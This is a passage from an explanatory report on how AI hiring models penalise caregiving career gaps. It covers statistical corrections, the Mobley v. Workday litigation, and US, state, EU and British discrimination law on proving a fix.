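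These experiments used fairly simple models and none predicted hiring decisions, so they can't show how much accuracy a hiring model would lose under a constraint on caregiving. They also tested the models on people from the same population as the training data. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee likewise assumes that the population stays the same. It is looser for small groups because its allowance for chance shrinks with the square root of a group's size, so the allowance is twice as large for 200 caregivers as for 800 other applicants.

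Changes in the applicant pool can undo a constraint. In the example where a phrase earned 4.6 points, suppose the share of men who use it rises from 10% to 30%. Men's average score would rise by 0.9 points, and the sexes' averages would no longer be equal, even with the same model. Pope and Sydnor's correction would be unaffected in this example, because it gives the phrase no weight.

An employer may still worry that any loss of accuracy means hiring worse people. Whether it does depends on what the labels measure. In the running example, the model's average squared error in predicting callbacks rises by about 1.5% when it stops using the gap. All the applicants are equally qualified by construction, so the model has only become worse at predicting the recruiters' prejudice. Zafar and colleagues make the related point that equal pass rates are most useful when past decisions were biased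 and can mislead when there is a reliable record of who was right for the job.

The worry is more justified when the labels come from a fair skills test. If a smaller share of caregivers than of other applicants can do the work, equal pass rates would require the employer to accept less qualified caregivers or reject better qualified people without gaps. Equal opportunity is a better target in that case because it allows pass rates to differ as long as qualified people in both groups have the same chance of passing. Zafar and colleagues also offer a version of their method that makes the covariance as small as possible while keeping the model's training loss, a measure of its errors, within a chosen percentage of the minimum. An employer could set that percentage to zero to reduce the covariance only as far as possible without increasing the training loss.

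### Adjusting a language model without training it

An employer who rents a language model usually can't retrain it with a constraint, but can still adjust its scores. To set separate cut-offs, the employer needs only each applicant's score and gap status. If an audit finds a nine-point penalty, adding nine points to every caregiver's score has the same effect as lowering their cut-off from 65 to 56. The adjustment is only as accurate as the audit's estimate of the penalty. With the 130 base résumés in the earlier example, the true penalty could plausibly be between 6.9 and 11.1 points. The employer would also have to measure it again whenever the developer updated the model.

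Software could also apply the correction to each résumé by writing versions with and without a gap and taking a weighted average of their scores. The payroll applicant would get 0.2 × 61 + 0.8 × 70 = 68.2, and so would the same applicant without a break. Scoring only the version without a gap would give both of them 70 and require half as many model calls. Either approach makes the score independent of the stated gap, but signals that appear in both versions could still lower it.

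Employers with past records could also feed the language model's score into a small model of their own, though they would then have to correct both the score and the small model. Pope and Sydnor's method would stop the small model from penalising the gap, but the score it received would already include the language model's nine-point deduction. Grabowicz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a bank uses a salary that discrimination has already lowered. They propose correcting the salary first and then the bank's decision.

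Yes-or-no answers are much harder to correct than scores. In the running example, deleting the gap and using a 10% cut-off passed 92% of applicants without a gap and 32% of caregivers. If the employer had only those answers, it could equalise the pass rates by accepting 88% of the rejected caregivers at random, but it couldn't tell which of them were best. An employer who plans to correct a language model's output should therefore ask it for scores.

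## When the law treats a caregiving gap as discrimination

The law does not always require an employer to remove a caregiving penalty it finds in its hiring model. United States federal law protects traits such as race, sex, age and disability, but not being a caregiver. The payroll applicant therefore cannot win a federal case just by proving that her break lowered her score by nine points. She has to connect the deduction to a protected trait, usually her sex.

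*Facilitating Future Workforce Participation for Stay-at-Home Parents* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that Congress wrote its laws on work and family for parents who keep their jobs. Those laws forbid discrimination over pregnancy, give some employees 12 weeks of unpaid leave, and guarantee nursing mothers time to express milk. They do little for a parent who leaves work for two years and then applies for a new job.

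### Treating mothers worse than fathers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, covers employers with at least 15 employees. Disparate treatment is one way to violate it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the requirements for such a claim in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in a lawsuit over hiring software. An applicant must show that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, that the employer rejected her, and that it treated similar people outside the group better or that something else about the rejection suggests discrimination. The facts must also point to an intention to discriminate.

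The Supreme Court applied Title VII to mothers in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971). The company refused applications from women with pre-school children but employed men with children of the same age. Most of the people it hired for the job were women, and the lower courts had found no sex discrimination. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the company had one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers.

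An employer whose model scored the payroll applicant 61 and a father with an identical résumé 70 would be applying much the same policy. The employer could not defend it by showing that women do well on average or that its statistics about mothers are accurate. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer. The Supreme Court held that even a true generalisation about women does not justify treating an individual woman differently.

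Assumptions about a mother's availability can also be disparate treatment. In *Chadwick v. WellPoint* (2009), a federal appeals court revived the claim of a mother of young triplets who had lost a promotion after her manager remarked on how much she had to deal with at home. A jury could conclude that the manager would not have assumed the same of a father.

This kind of claim usually fails against a model that deducts nine points for a caregiving gap from mothers and fathers alike. The closest precedent is an age case, *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), in which a company fired a 62-year-old a few weeks before he reached the ten years of service that would have made his pension rights permanent. Older workers tend to have more years of service, but the Supreme Court held that acting on years of service is not the same as acting on age. By the same reasoning, acting on a caregiving gap is not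 the same as acting on sex, even if 91% of the people with gaps are women.

The Court left room for a possible exception when an employer picks a feature because it expects that feature to single out older workers. Similarly, an employer who told its software to reject applicants with two-year breaks in order to avoid hiring mothers would probably be discriminating intentionally, even though the instruction doesn't mention sex, but the motive would be hard to prove.

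These rules are hard to apply to hiring models because a model may behave in ways that nobody chose. The California court held that knowing a policy has harmful effects is not enough to show that an employer intended them. So a company that audits its model, finds a caregiving penalty and keeps using the model has not necessarily committed disparate treatment, though it has made its position worse in other ways.

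It is less clear how a court would rule if a language model marked down "full-time mother" but not "full-time father" without any instruction to do so. The applicant would argue that the employer is applying the Martin Marietta policy through software. The employer would reply that it never adopted such a policy and did not know about it. That reply would be weaker after an audit had shown the employer the difference, because the employer would then be knowingly using a tool that treats the sexes differently, not just one with unequal effects.

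The ban on disparate treatment also limits how employers can repair a model. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars them from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of sex or race. If a court treats a model's score as the result of such a test, separate cut-offs for women and men are illegal. Adding nine points for every caregiving gap is legally much safer, because the points go to anyone with a gap, including fathers, and not to women without one.

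### A neutral rule that falls more heavily on women

An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. The Supreme Court established this doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), about a North Carolina company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements applied to everyone but excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

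An applicant has to show that a specific employment practice caused a significant disparity between protected groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Disparate impact is the natural federal claim for the payroll applicant, and it also covers a penalty that the model rebuilds from other information. Suppose her employer deleted the caregiving gap, and the model learned to mark down 60 phrases that mothers use slightly more often. She could probably never work out which phrases hurt her. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a court treat a decision-making process as a single practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, so she could challenge the model as a whole. Deleting the gap would not be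 a defence if the model still rejected disproportionately many women.

A woman challenging a penalty for caregiving gaps faces a difficulty because the law compares women with men, not people with and without gaps. In the invented pool where a gap cut a person's chance of a callback by two-thirds, the average callback rates for women and men differed by less than two percentage points, which a court may consider too small a difference. She would have a stronger case if she showed that women in the employer's own applicant pool have gaps more often than the women in that example.

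Fathers with caregiving gaps usually have no claim of this kind. The rule hurts a father as much as it hurts a mother with the same gap, but he doesn't belong to the group it disadvantages.

A disparate impact claim also offers fewer remedies, because Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. An applicant who proves disparate impact can get back pay and a court order, which could require the employer to change or stop using the model.

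### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are now applying these rules to hiring software in *Mobley v. Workday*, the case that produced the 2024 order. Workday sells software that companies use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it from 2017 on and got none of them. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing as a contractor for the company that was hiring. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected 55 minutes later.

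Workday first argued that the discrimination statutes did not cover it because it was a software vendor, not an employer. Judge Rita Lin rejected this in July 2024 because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that companies delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's tools. She contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, where the company that made the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

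Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. She accepted that the tools could plausibly have detected his race and age from his résumé, which listed a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and a graduation date of 1995. But she did not infer from this that Workday meant to use those traits.

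The case has since grown. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The plaintiffs had to meet only a lenient standard for this step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In November 2025 Mobley asked to add three more plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination.

Employment gaps became part of the case through a disability claim. One of the new plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin dismissed her claim in March 2026 because it contained no facts about how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities, but allowed her to try again. The new version alleged that the tools use employment gaps, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, all of which correlate with conditions such as cancer (HR Dive, 2026).

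On June 22, 2026, Lin let this claim go ahead. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes it as a claim that the software can weed out applicants using "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. No other American litigation has come as close to the subject of caregiving gaps, but the ruling decided very little about them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday had objected to the new allegations on procedural grounds, saying that Hughes did not have permission to add them, and Lin held that she did. In a discussion of the ruling by lawyers at Duane Morris, one notes that Workday had not challenged whether the allegations were sufficient.

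The ruling does not establish that Workday's tools mark down gaps or that doing so would be illegal. Workday says the claims are false. It told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability".

That statement could be true without answering the claim. Years of experience and recent use of a payroll system are job qualifications, but someone who takes two years off for chemotherapy or to care for a child has less of both. In the earlier payroll example, a model given only experience and graduation year reproduced the whole caregiving penalty. Workday also says it tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. That reply is more relevant, but its value depends on what the tests compare.

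On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of classes of applicants. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, they allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' current workforces, which could reproduce existing biases, but Workday disputes this.

Workday filed its opposition on November 10, along with a motion to break up the group of more than 15,000 people suing over age. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer configures them separately, and that there is no evidence the features ever scored most of the group. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

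Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. This reasonably challenges the causation element, but it is weak evidence that the features are fair. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. When rejection is that common, applicants' experiences with the two groups of employers would look similar even if some of the software discriminated. Scoring the same résumés with and without a gap would be far more informative.

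Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Under the existing rulings, the payroll applicant could sue the vendor as well as the employer, at least in this court, if the employer had given the vendor the job of rejecting applicants. She would still have to link her gap to sex, because the reported allegation about gaps concerns illness.

### Laws that protect caregivers directly

Some federal rules protect particular caregivers. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers from rejecting a qualified applicant because of the known disability of someone the applicant has a relationship with. An applicant whose résumé says she left work to look after a disabled son could invoke this rule if the employer, or perhaps its model, counted his disability against her. The rule would not help the payroll applicant, whose children are not disabled.

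Regulations under the Family and Medical Leave Act also forbid employers to count leave taken under the Act against someone in hiring. But the leave lasts 12 weeks, and according to the Yale essay, 44% of American employees are not eligible for it. A person on leave still has a job, so the leave may not appear on a résumé. Disputes are more likely to involve a current employer's data. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* mentions plaintiffs who say that a company chose people for layoffs using algorithm-assisted rankings that gave lower scores to people on approved medical or family leave.

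A few states and cities go further and make caregiving itself a protected trait. New York City has protected "caregiver status" since 2016. The term covers people who provide direct and ongoing care for a minor child, or for a disabled relative or household member who depends on them. Since January 2025, the Illinois Human Rights Act has protected "family responsibilities", which means that a person provides, or is perceived to provide, personal care to a family member. Personal care includes meeting the basic medical, hygiene, nutritional or safety needs of someone who cannot meet them alone, so it should cover caring for a small child. Alaska protects parenthood, and Delaware and the District of Columbia also protect family responsibilities.

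Under these laws, an applicant no longer has to show that a penalty for caregiving is really about sex, and fathers have the same protection as mothers. But having a caregiving gap is not quite the same as being a caregiver. The employers in Weisshaar's experiment called back employed parents about three times as often as stay-at-home parents, so they were evidently willing to consider caregivers who had kept working. An employer in New York could likewise argue in its defence that it objects to time away from work, not to parenthood.

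Weisshaar's comparison with laid-off parents would rebut that defence. If a model also favours laid-off applicants over caregivers who have been away just as long, it is probably penalising the caregivers for having cared for a child, which is very close to what the statute protects.

The timing of the care could also matter, since both definitions seem to describe someone who is providing care now. The payroll applicant still has young children, so she should qualify. A man who looked after his father for two years and applied for work after his father died may not. He could argue that the employer perceived him as a caregiver, but that would be difficult if his résumé mentioned the death.

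New York City offers two other routes. Its human rights law covers policies with a disparate impact on any protected group, including caregivers. A complainant can therefore compare caregivers with non-caregivers, so the large difference between them is not diluted in an average for all women. The complainant also does not have to identify which of a group of policies caused the disparity. Since 2013 the city has also forbidden employers to base hiring decisions on an applicant's unemployment unless they have a substantial job-related reason. The law defines unemployment as having no job while being available for work and looking for it, so it would protect both the payroll applicant today and Weisshaar's laid-off applicants.

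The Yale essay proposes adding parental status to Title VII, which would extend this kind of protection nationwide. It also suggests offering an existing tax credit, usually worth $2,400 per worker, to employers who hire returning parents. The credit might change an employer's policy, but it would not change a model's scores unless the employer also changed the model.

### State rules on AI and proxies

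Three states have written rules specifically for automated decisions in employment, and they handle proxies differently.

| State | Main rule for hiring | Treatment of proxies | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No automated system or selection criterion may discriminate on a protected basis | Defines a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected basis | October 1, 2025 |
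| Illinois | No AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected classes | Names one proxy, zip codes, and forbids using them in place of protected classes | January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado | Employers using high-risk AI must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Relies on a general definition of algorithmic discrimination | Scheduled, as of March 2026, for the end of June 2026 |

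California's regulations do not specify how close the correlation in their definition has to be. In the first invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 91% of the people with a caregiving gap were women, but the correlation coefficient between having a gap and being a woman was only 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match. An applicant's lawyer would cite the 91% figure, and the employer's lawyer would cite the coefficient. The 91% figure seems more relevant to a rule about gaps because it describes the people the rule affects.

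Showing that a caregiving gap is a proxy would not be enough to prove discrimination, because California forbids only proxies that discriminate. The definition of a proxy mainly makes it harder for an employer to argue that a feature is harmless because it is not itself a protected trait. The applicant would still need to tie the gap to sex or another protected trait, since California's employment law does not list caregiving as one.

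California's rules may apply well beyond the state. In the June 2026 ruling, Lin also held that people elsewhere could sue Workday under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, because they alleged that Workday designs and operates its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman and colleagues explain that she treated Workday as directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employers that use its tools are also liable.

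The Illinois rule could be stronger for caregivers even though it names only zip codes as a proxy. It applies to any AI with a discriminatory effect, whatever feature produces the effect and whether or not anyone intended it. It is also part of the same statute that now protects family responsibilities. Together, the two provisions should cover a model that rejects caregivers because of a gap, a phrase or a combination of weak signals. It is again unclear whether a penalty for past care counts as discrimination against people who provide care.

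Colorado's 2024 Act works more like a safety regulation. It mainly requires employers and developers to manage the risk, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so the payroll applicant could not use it to sue. The legislature had already postponed the start once, from February 2026 to the end of June. Employers there should check the current text and date before relying on the 2024 version.

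### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union law makes a similar distinction under different names. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a rule if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but cannot justify direct discrimination, with narrow exceptions. Whether an employer can defend penalising a caregiving gap therefore depends largely on which category the penalty falls into.

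Some criteria are so closely tied to sex that using them is direct discrimination, even if they do not mention sex. In *Dekker* (1990), an employer refused to hire a pregnant woman because of what her absence would cost. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. It made no difference that all the other applicants were women. In later cases about religion and disability, the Court has asked whether a criterion is "inextricably linked" to the protected trait.

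A caregiving gap does not meet that standard, because a few men take such breaks too. In *Leone* (2014), the Court considered a French pension advantage for civil servants who had interrupted their careers for at least two months for each child. Women met this condition almost automatically through compulsory maternity leave, but few men did. The Court treated this as indirect discrimination against men. By the same analysis, a hiring model that marks down career breaks would indirectly discriminate against women, because it disadvantages the group that the French rule favored.

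If a model penalized a woman for a gap consisting only of the weeks she took off to give birth and recover, however, the reasoning in *Dekker* would apply. The payroll applicant's two-year break probably includes some such weeks, but a deduction for the whole break would not single them out.

The Court also protects people who care for someone with a disability. In *Coleman* (2008), it held that an employer may not treat a mother less favourably because her child is disabled. In *Bervidi* (2025), it extended the ban on indirect disability discrimination to employees who care for a disabled child. These parents might therefore be able to challenge a neutral rule against long career breaks without having to argue sex discrimination.

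### The British tests

Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses the same two categories. The best-known British case on proxies for sex is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). A council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination because the pension age depended on sex. The council's motive, to help people on low incomes, was irrelevant.

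A British court will treat a hiring model's criterion as the same as a protected trait only if the two match much more exactly than caregiving gaps match sex. But an employer whose model treats women and men differently cannot defend itself by showing that it meant well. A language model that marked down "full-time mother" but not "full-time father" would therefore be easier to challenge in Britain than in the United States, where the employer could argue that nobody intended the difference.

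Britain also forbids treating a woman unfavourably because she has taken maternity leave, which can last up to a year. To prove her claim, she does not have to compare her treatment with a man's. This rule would protect an applicant whose résumé mentions the leave, but it would not cover the time after she left her job.

For most caregiving gaps, the claim would be for indirect discrimination. The payroll applicant would have to show that the model's rule puts women at a particular disadvantage, that it put her at that disadvantage, and that the employer cannot justify it. Two rulings make the first point easier to prove than it might seem.

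In *Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care* (2021), a community nurse could not meet a new requirement to work some weekends because of her caring responsibilities. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that tribunals must treat it as established that women bear more of the burden of childcare than men. A claimant still has to show that the rule in question disadvantages women as a result, which should be easier when the rule penalises long career breaks.

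*Essop v Home Office* (2017) is useful for challenging models that nobody fully understands. Older candidates and those from ethnic minorities passed a civil service promotion test less often than others, and no one could say why. The Supreme Court held that the candidates did not have to explain the difference, only to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. An applicant facing a rebuilt penalty would be in the same position, able to show that the model passes fewer women but not which words in their résumés it responds to.

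British law now lets fathers bring a claim as well. The change follows *CHEZ* (2015), in which a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma could not read her meter either, and the Court of Justice allowed her to rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. Since January 2024, the Equality Act has covered people outside a disadvantaged group who suffer substantively the same disadvantage as its members. If a model's deduction for a two-year caregiving break indirectly discriminates against women, a father who loses the same nine points can also challenge it.

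## What proof of a fix the law would accept

Suppose the payroll applicant's employer changes its hiring model and announces that the caregiving penalty is gone. It could support the claim by showing that the model no longer receives the gap, that women and men pass at similar rates, that any remaining penalty reflects the needs of the job, that no fairer model would work as well, or that someone has audited the model. Each kind of evidence carries weight under some law, but an employer could produce several of these kinds for a model that still marks down caregivers.

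### The gap is no longer an input

Deleting the gap is the easiest fix to prove. It helps against a claim of disparate treatment, because a model cannot score "full-time mother" below "full-time father" if neither phrase is in its input. But this proof is incomplete. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) notes that fairness researchers often equate disparate treatment with using a protected variable, while the legal test depends on context. An employer who deleted the gap but set the model to favour recent graduates, in order to avoid hiring mothers, would still be discriminating on purpose.

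Deletion does not answer a disparate impact claim if the penalty returns through other signals, as 3.7 of the original 10.4 points do in the running example. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that policymakers may also expect developers to find and remove strong proxies. Removing them would work in the running example, which has only one signal, but an employer could do so and still leave in 60 weak phrases that together restore as much of the penalty.

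### Women and men pass at similar rates

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. For sex, the calculation is:

ratio = lower pass rate / higher pass rate

A result below 0.8 suggests disparate impact. In the running example, 36% of women and 4% of men have a caregiving gap. If the employer passes applicants at the rates the model predicts, the original model passes 0.36 × 4.9% + 0.64 × 15.3% = 11.6% of women and 14.9% of men. The table compares this with the model after deletion, and with the original model in a pool where fewer women have gaps:

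| Model | Women with a gap | Women who pass | Men who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 11.6% | 14.9% | 0.78 |
| Gap deleted | 36% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 0.91 |
| Original | 20% | 13.2% | 14.9% | 0.89 |

The original model fails and the model without the gap passes, although 36% of the caregiver penalty remains. In the last row, the employer has fixed nothing, and its model still cuts a caregiver's chances by two-thirds. It passes because fewer of the women who applied have gaps. When 4% of men are caregivers, the original model fails only if about a third of the women have a gap.

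The result also depends on how the employer uses the scores. If it reads every application with a predicted chance above 10%, the original model lets through 64% of women and 96% of men, a ratio of 0.67. Deleting the gap raises the ratio to only 0.79, so the repair that passed in the table narrowly fails here.

Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as disparate impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on few applicants. With 500 women and 500 men, the original model's 3.3-point difference could be due to chance. With 10,000 of each, even the 1.2-point difference that remains after deletion would be statistically significant, though a court might still consider it too small to matter.

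In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that balanced final promotions were no defense for an employer whose test disproportionately excluded Black candidates. An employer whose model rejects caregivers therefore cannot defend it by having recruiters hire more women at the interview stage.

Comparing caregivers with everyone else reveals much more. The ratio is 0.32 for the original model and 0.73 after deletion, so both would fail a four-fifths test. Title VII does not require this comparison, though New York City's protection of caregivers might.

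A ratio shows a disparity between groups but not its cause. As *PopResume* explains, liability depends on whether the disparity arises from qualifications the job requires.

### The job justifies the penalty

Title VII does not define what makes a practice job-related or necessary for the business, so employers have relied on the Uniform Guidelines to determine what kinds of evidence count.

The most direct evidence would come from a study of job performance, which the Guidelines call a criterion-related validity study. The employer could compare payroll staff who had a caregiving gap when they were hired with staff who did not, using a measure such as errors per month. If a tenth of the staff had a gap and performed 0.2 standard deviations worse on average, the correlation between the gap and performance would be 0.06. The employer would need records on about 2,200 people to have an 80%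 chance of detecting that. The results would also be biased if the employer had hired only the most impressive applicants with gaps.

Such a study should also include people who had been out of work for just as long after a layoff. If both groups made the same number of extra errors, the employer could justify a deduction for time away from payroll work, but not an extra one for childcare.

Another option is to show content validity, meaning that the selection procedure contains a representative sample of the work. A timed payroll exercise does, but a caregiving gap involves no payroll work. The employer could also try to establish what the Guidelines call construct validity by showing that the gap measures something the job requires, such as reliability. It would need data on how reliable returners are, not just recruiters' doubts about them.

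Existing research would not help this employer much. The Greek study of teachers supports counting time away in at least one occupation, but Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that earlier experience hardly predicts performance across jobs in general. Neither result supports an additional penalty for caregiving.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, would require much less proof. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office argues that an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It objects to the 34 "essential" documentation requirements that the Guidelines impose on a study of job performance, and it treats selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks as job-related unless someone proves otherwise.

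On that reading, an employer could probably defend a preference for recent payroll experience without any study. Deducting more for a childcare gap than for a layoff would be harder to defend, but the employer might cite concerns about commitment, and under the opinion, only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" would create liability. The opinion does not bind the courts, so an employer who relied on it instead of collecting evidence would risk liability if judges read the law differently.

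### No fairer model would work as well

Even an employer who proves business necessity can lose if a less discriminatory alternative exists. For the payroll applicant, the obvious alternative is the same model without the nine-point deduction. The employer may answer that this model is less accurate, but in the running example it is less accurate only at predicting the recruiters' prejudice.

Black, Koepke and colleagues anticipate this kind of argument in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). They say courts should make a company justify how it measures performance, because otherwise it could choose a measure that rules out every fairer model.

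Black and colleagues' main proposal is to make the employer search for fairer models. For almost any prediction task, developers can build many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, and some will have less disparate impact than others. Black and colleagues conclude that a model is hardly "necessary" if its developer could have found an equally accurate and fairer one with reasonable effort. The employer would have to document its search as part of its defence, and the applicant could still point to an alternative the employer missed.

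The case for putting this burden on the employer is partly practical. The payroll applicant does not have the training data or the software, and may not have the money to hire someone who could use them. The employer's developers already compare many versions of a model for accuracy, so also comparing the versions' disparities adds little work.

The legal history is less clear. In *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court left it to the worker to show an alternative. Three years later, the Uniform Guidelines told employers to make a reasonable search. The Court made the worker's task harder in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, decided on June 5, 1989. In 1991, Congress restored the law on alternatives as it had stood on June 4, 1989, but that law was unsettled. Black and colleagues read the history as leaving room for a duty to search. The Office of Legal Counsel reads it as requiring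 the worker to prove that the alternative is equally effective, including on cost, and says the employer wins if there is a reasonable dispute about effectiveness or cost.

At least one such search has been done outside hiring. Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. It then tried every possible subset of the model's inputs and adjusted its training settings. Black and colleagues report that, with this fairly limited search, the monitor found models that performed comparably with less disparity.

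Companies worry that a duty to search has no natural end, because another attempt might always find something better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule. The developer keeps training new models until:

value of reducing the disparity by one point × expected reduction from one more model ≤ cost of one more model

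The expected reduction is unknown, so the method calculates an upper limit for it. It takes the whole disparity of the best model so far, which is the most another model could remove, and multiplies it by an upper bound on the chance that the next model will be better. If the best model passes women 1.2 percentage points less often than men, and the next one has at most a 5% chance of beating it, the expected reduction is at most 0.06 points. The employer could show a court this calculation as evidence that it had searched enough.

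Hays and colleagues tested the rule with three types of model on public datasets, including ones about employment status and mortgages. Among models from the same training process, disparity often varied by about 20%, but accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in some cases fewer than ten models were enough. They say industry data might behave differently, and the same could be true of real hiring data.

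Such a certificate covers only the training process that the employer chose. Suppose the employer deletes the gap in the running example and retrains a linear model 60 times on the same past decisions. Every version will learn roughly the same penalty for the signal, because that penalty best fits the data. The certificate would correctly show that more retraining is pointless. Yet one run of Pope and Sydnor's method, which includes the gap in training and then gives everyone the same value for it, would remove the whole penalty. Hays and colleagues describe their procedure as one part of a larger search. For caregiving gaps the other parts matter more, so the employer should compare different labels and corrections before it compares random versions of one model.

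The employer also needs to choose the right goal for the search. An employer who looks only for equal pass rates for women and men might select the earlier model that rewarded a phrase common on women's résumés but still deducted 5.7 points for a gap.

### When the correction is itself discrimination

An employer who tries to avoid disparate impact can end up committing disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the firefighters who had earned promotion. To act because of race, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a suit, and it did not have one.

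*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws the broad lesson from the case that even a correction that looks neutral can be disparate treatment if race is the reason for it. But the Court also said that, before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. New Haven acted after the firefighters had studied for and taken the exam. This suggests that repairing a model before anyone applies is legally much safer than throwing out a shortlist because too many men are on it.

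The legal risk also depends on how the employer uses data on applicants' sex. Testing whether a model passes women less often than men is the least risky use, because it changes nobody's score, and New York City requires some employers to do it. Giving women extra points or a lower cut-off is the riskiest, because a 1991 law bans adjusting test results by sex.

Training is the disputed case. An employer might choose the model with the smallest difference between women and men, or limit that difference during training, and then score everyone by the same formula. Black and colleagues would often require a search for such a model. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it extends its objections to sex. It cites law professor Gail Heriot's argument that disparate impact liability makes almost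 everything presumptively illegal, and it concludes that the threat of liability pushes employers towards quotas.

Quotas are a reasonable worry where an employer can avoid a lawsuit only by matching percentages. They are a weaker objection to removing a caregiving penalty, which an employer can do without setting a target for women. The opinion also only partly avoids the problem it describes, because a worker can still win by proving that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. An employer cannot know whether such a practice is available without comparing results by group.

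Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports a more basic objection from former EEOC leaders, that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone and ignores how the majority reconciled the two parts of Title VII. Most of the opinion's constitutional argument concerns race. Courts apply a somewhat less demanding constitutional test to distinctions based on sex, so the argument may be weaker when applied to the payroll applicant's claim.

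A man who loses out because of a correction can sue too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard than anyone else. If the employer in the running example removes the penalty and keeps the number of interviews the same, the chance of an interview for a man without a gap falls from 15.3% to 13.2%. He might claim that the employer made the change to favour women.

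Federal guidance gives an opponent of the fix an argument. In July 2025 the Justice Department issued discrimination guidance that warns organisations receiving federal money against using neutral criteria as unlawful proxies for race or sex. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) lists some of the criteria the guidance discourages, including "lived experience" and "socioeconomic status". Giving applicants credit for time spent caring could look similar. An opponent can therefore argue that an employer who compensates for a model's penalty on caregiving gaps is still using those gaps as a proxy for sex, as the model can when it penalises them.

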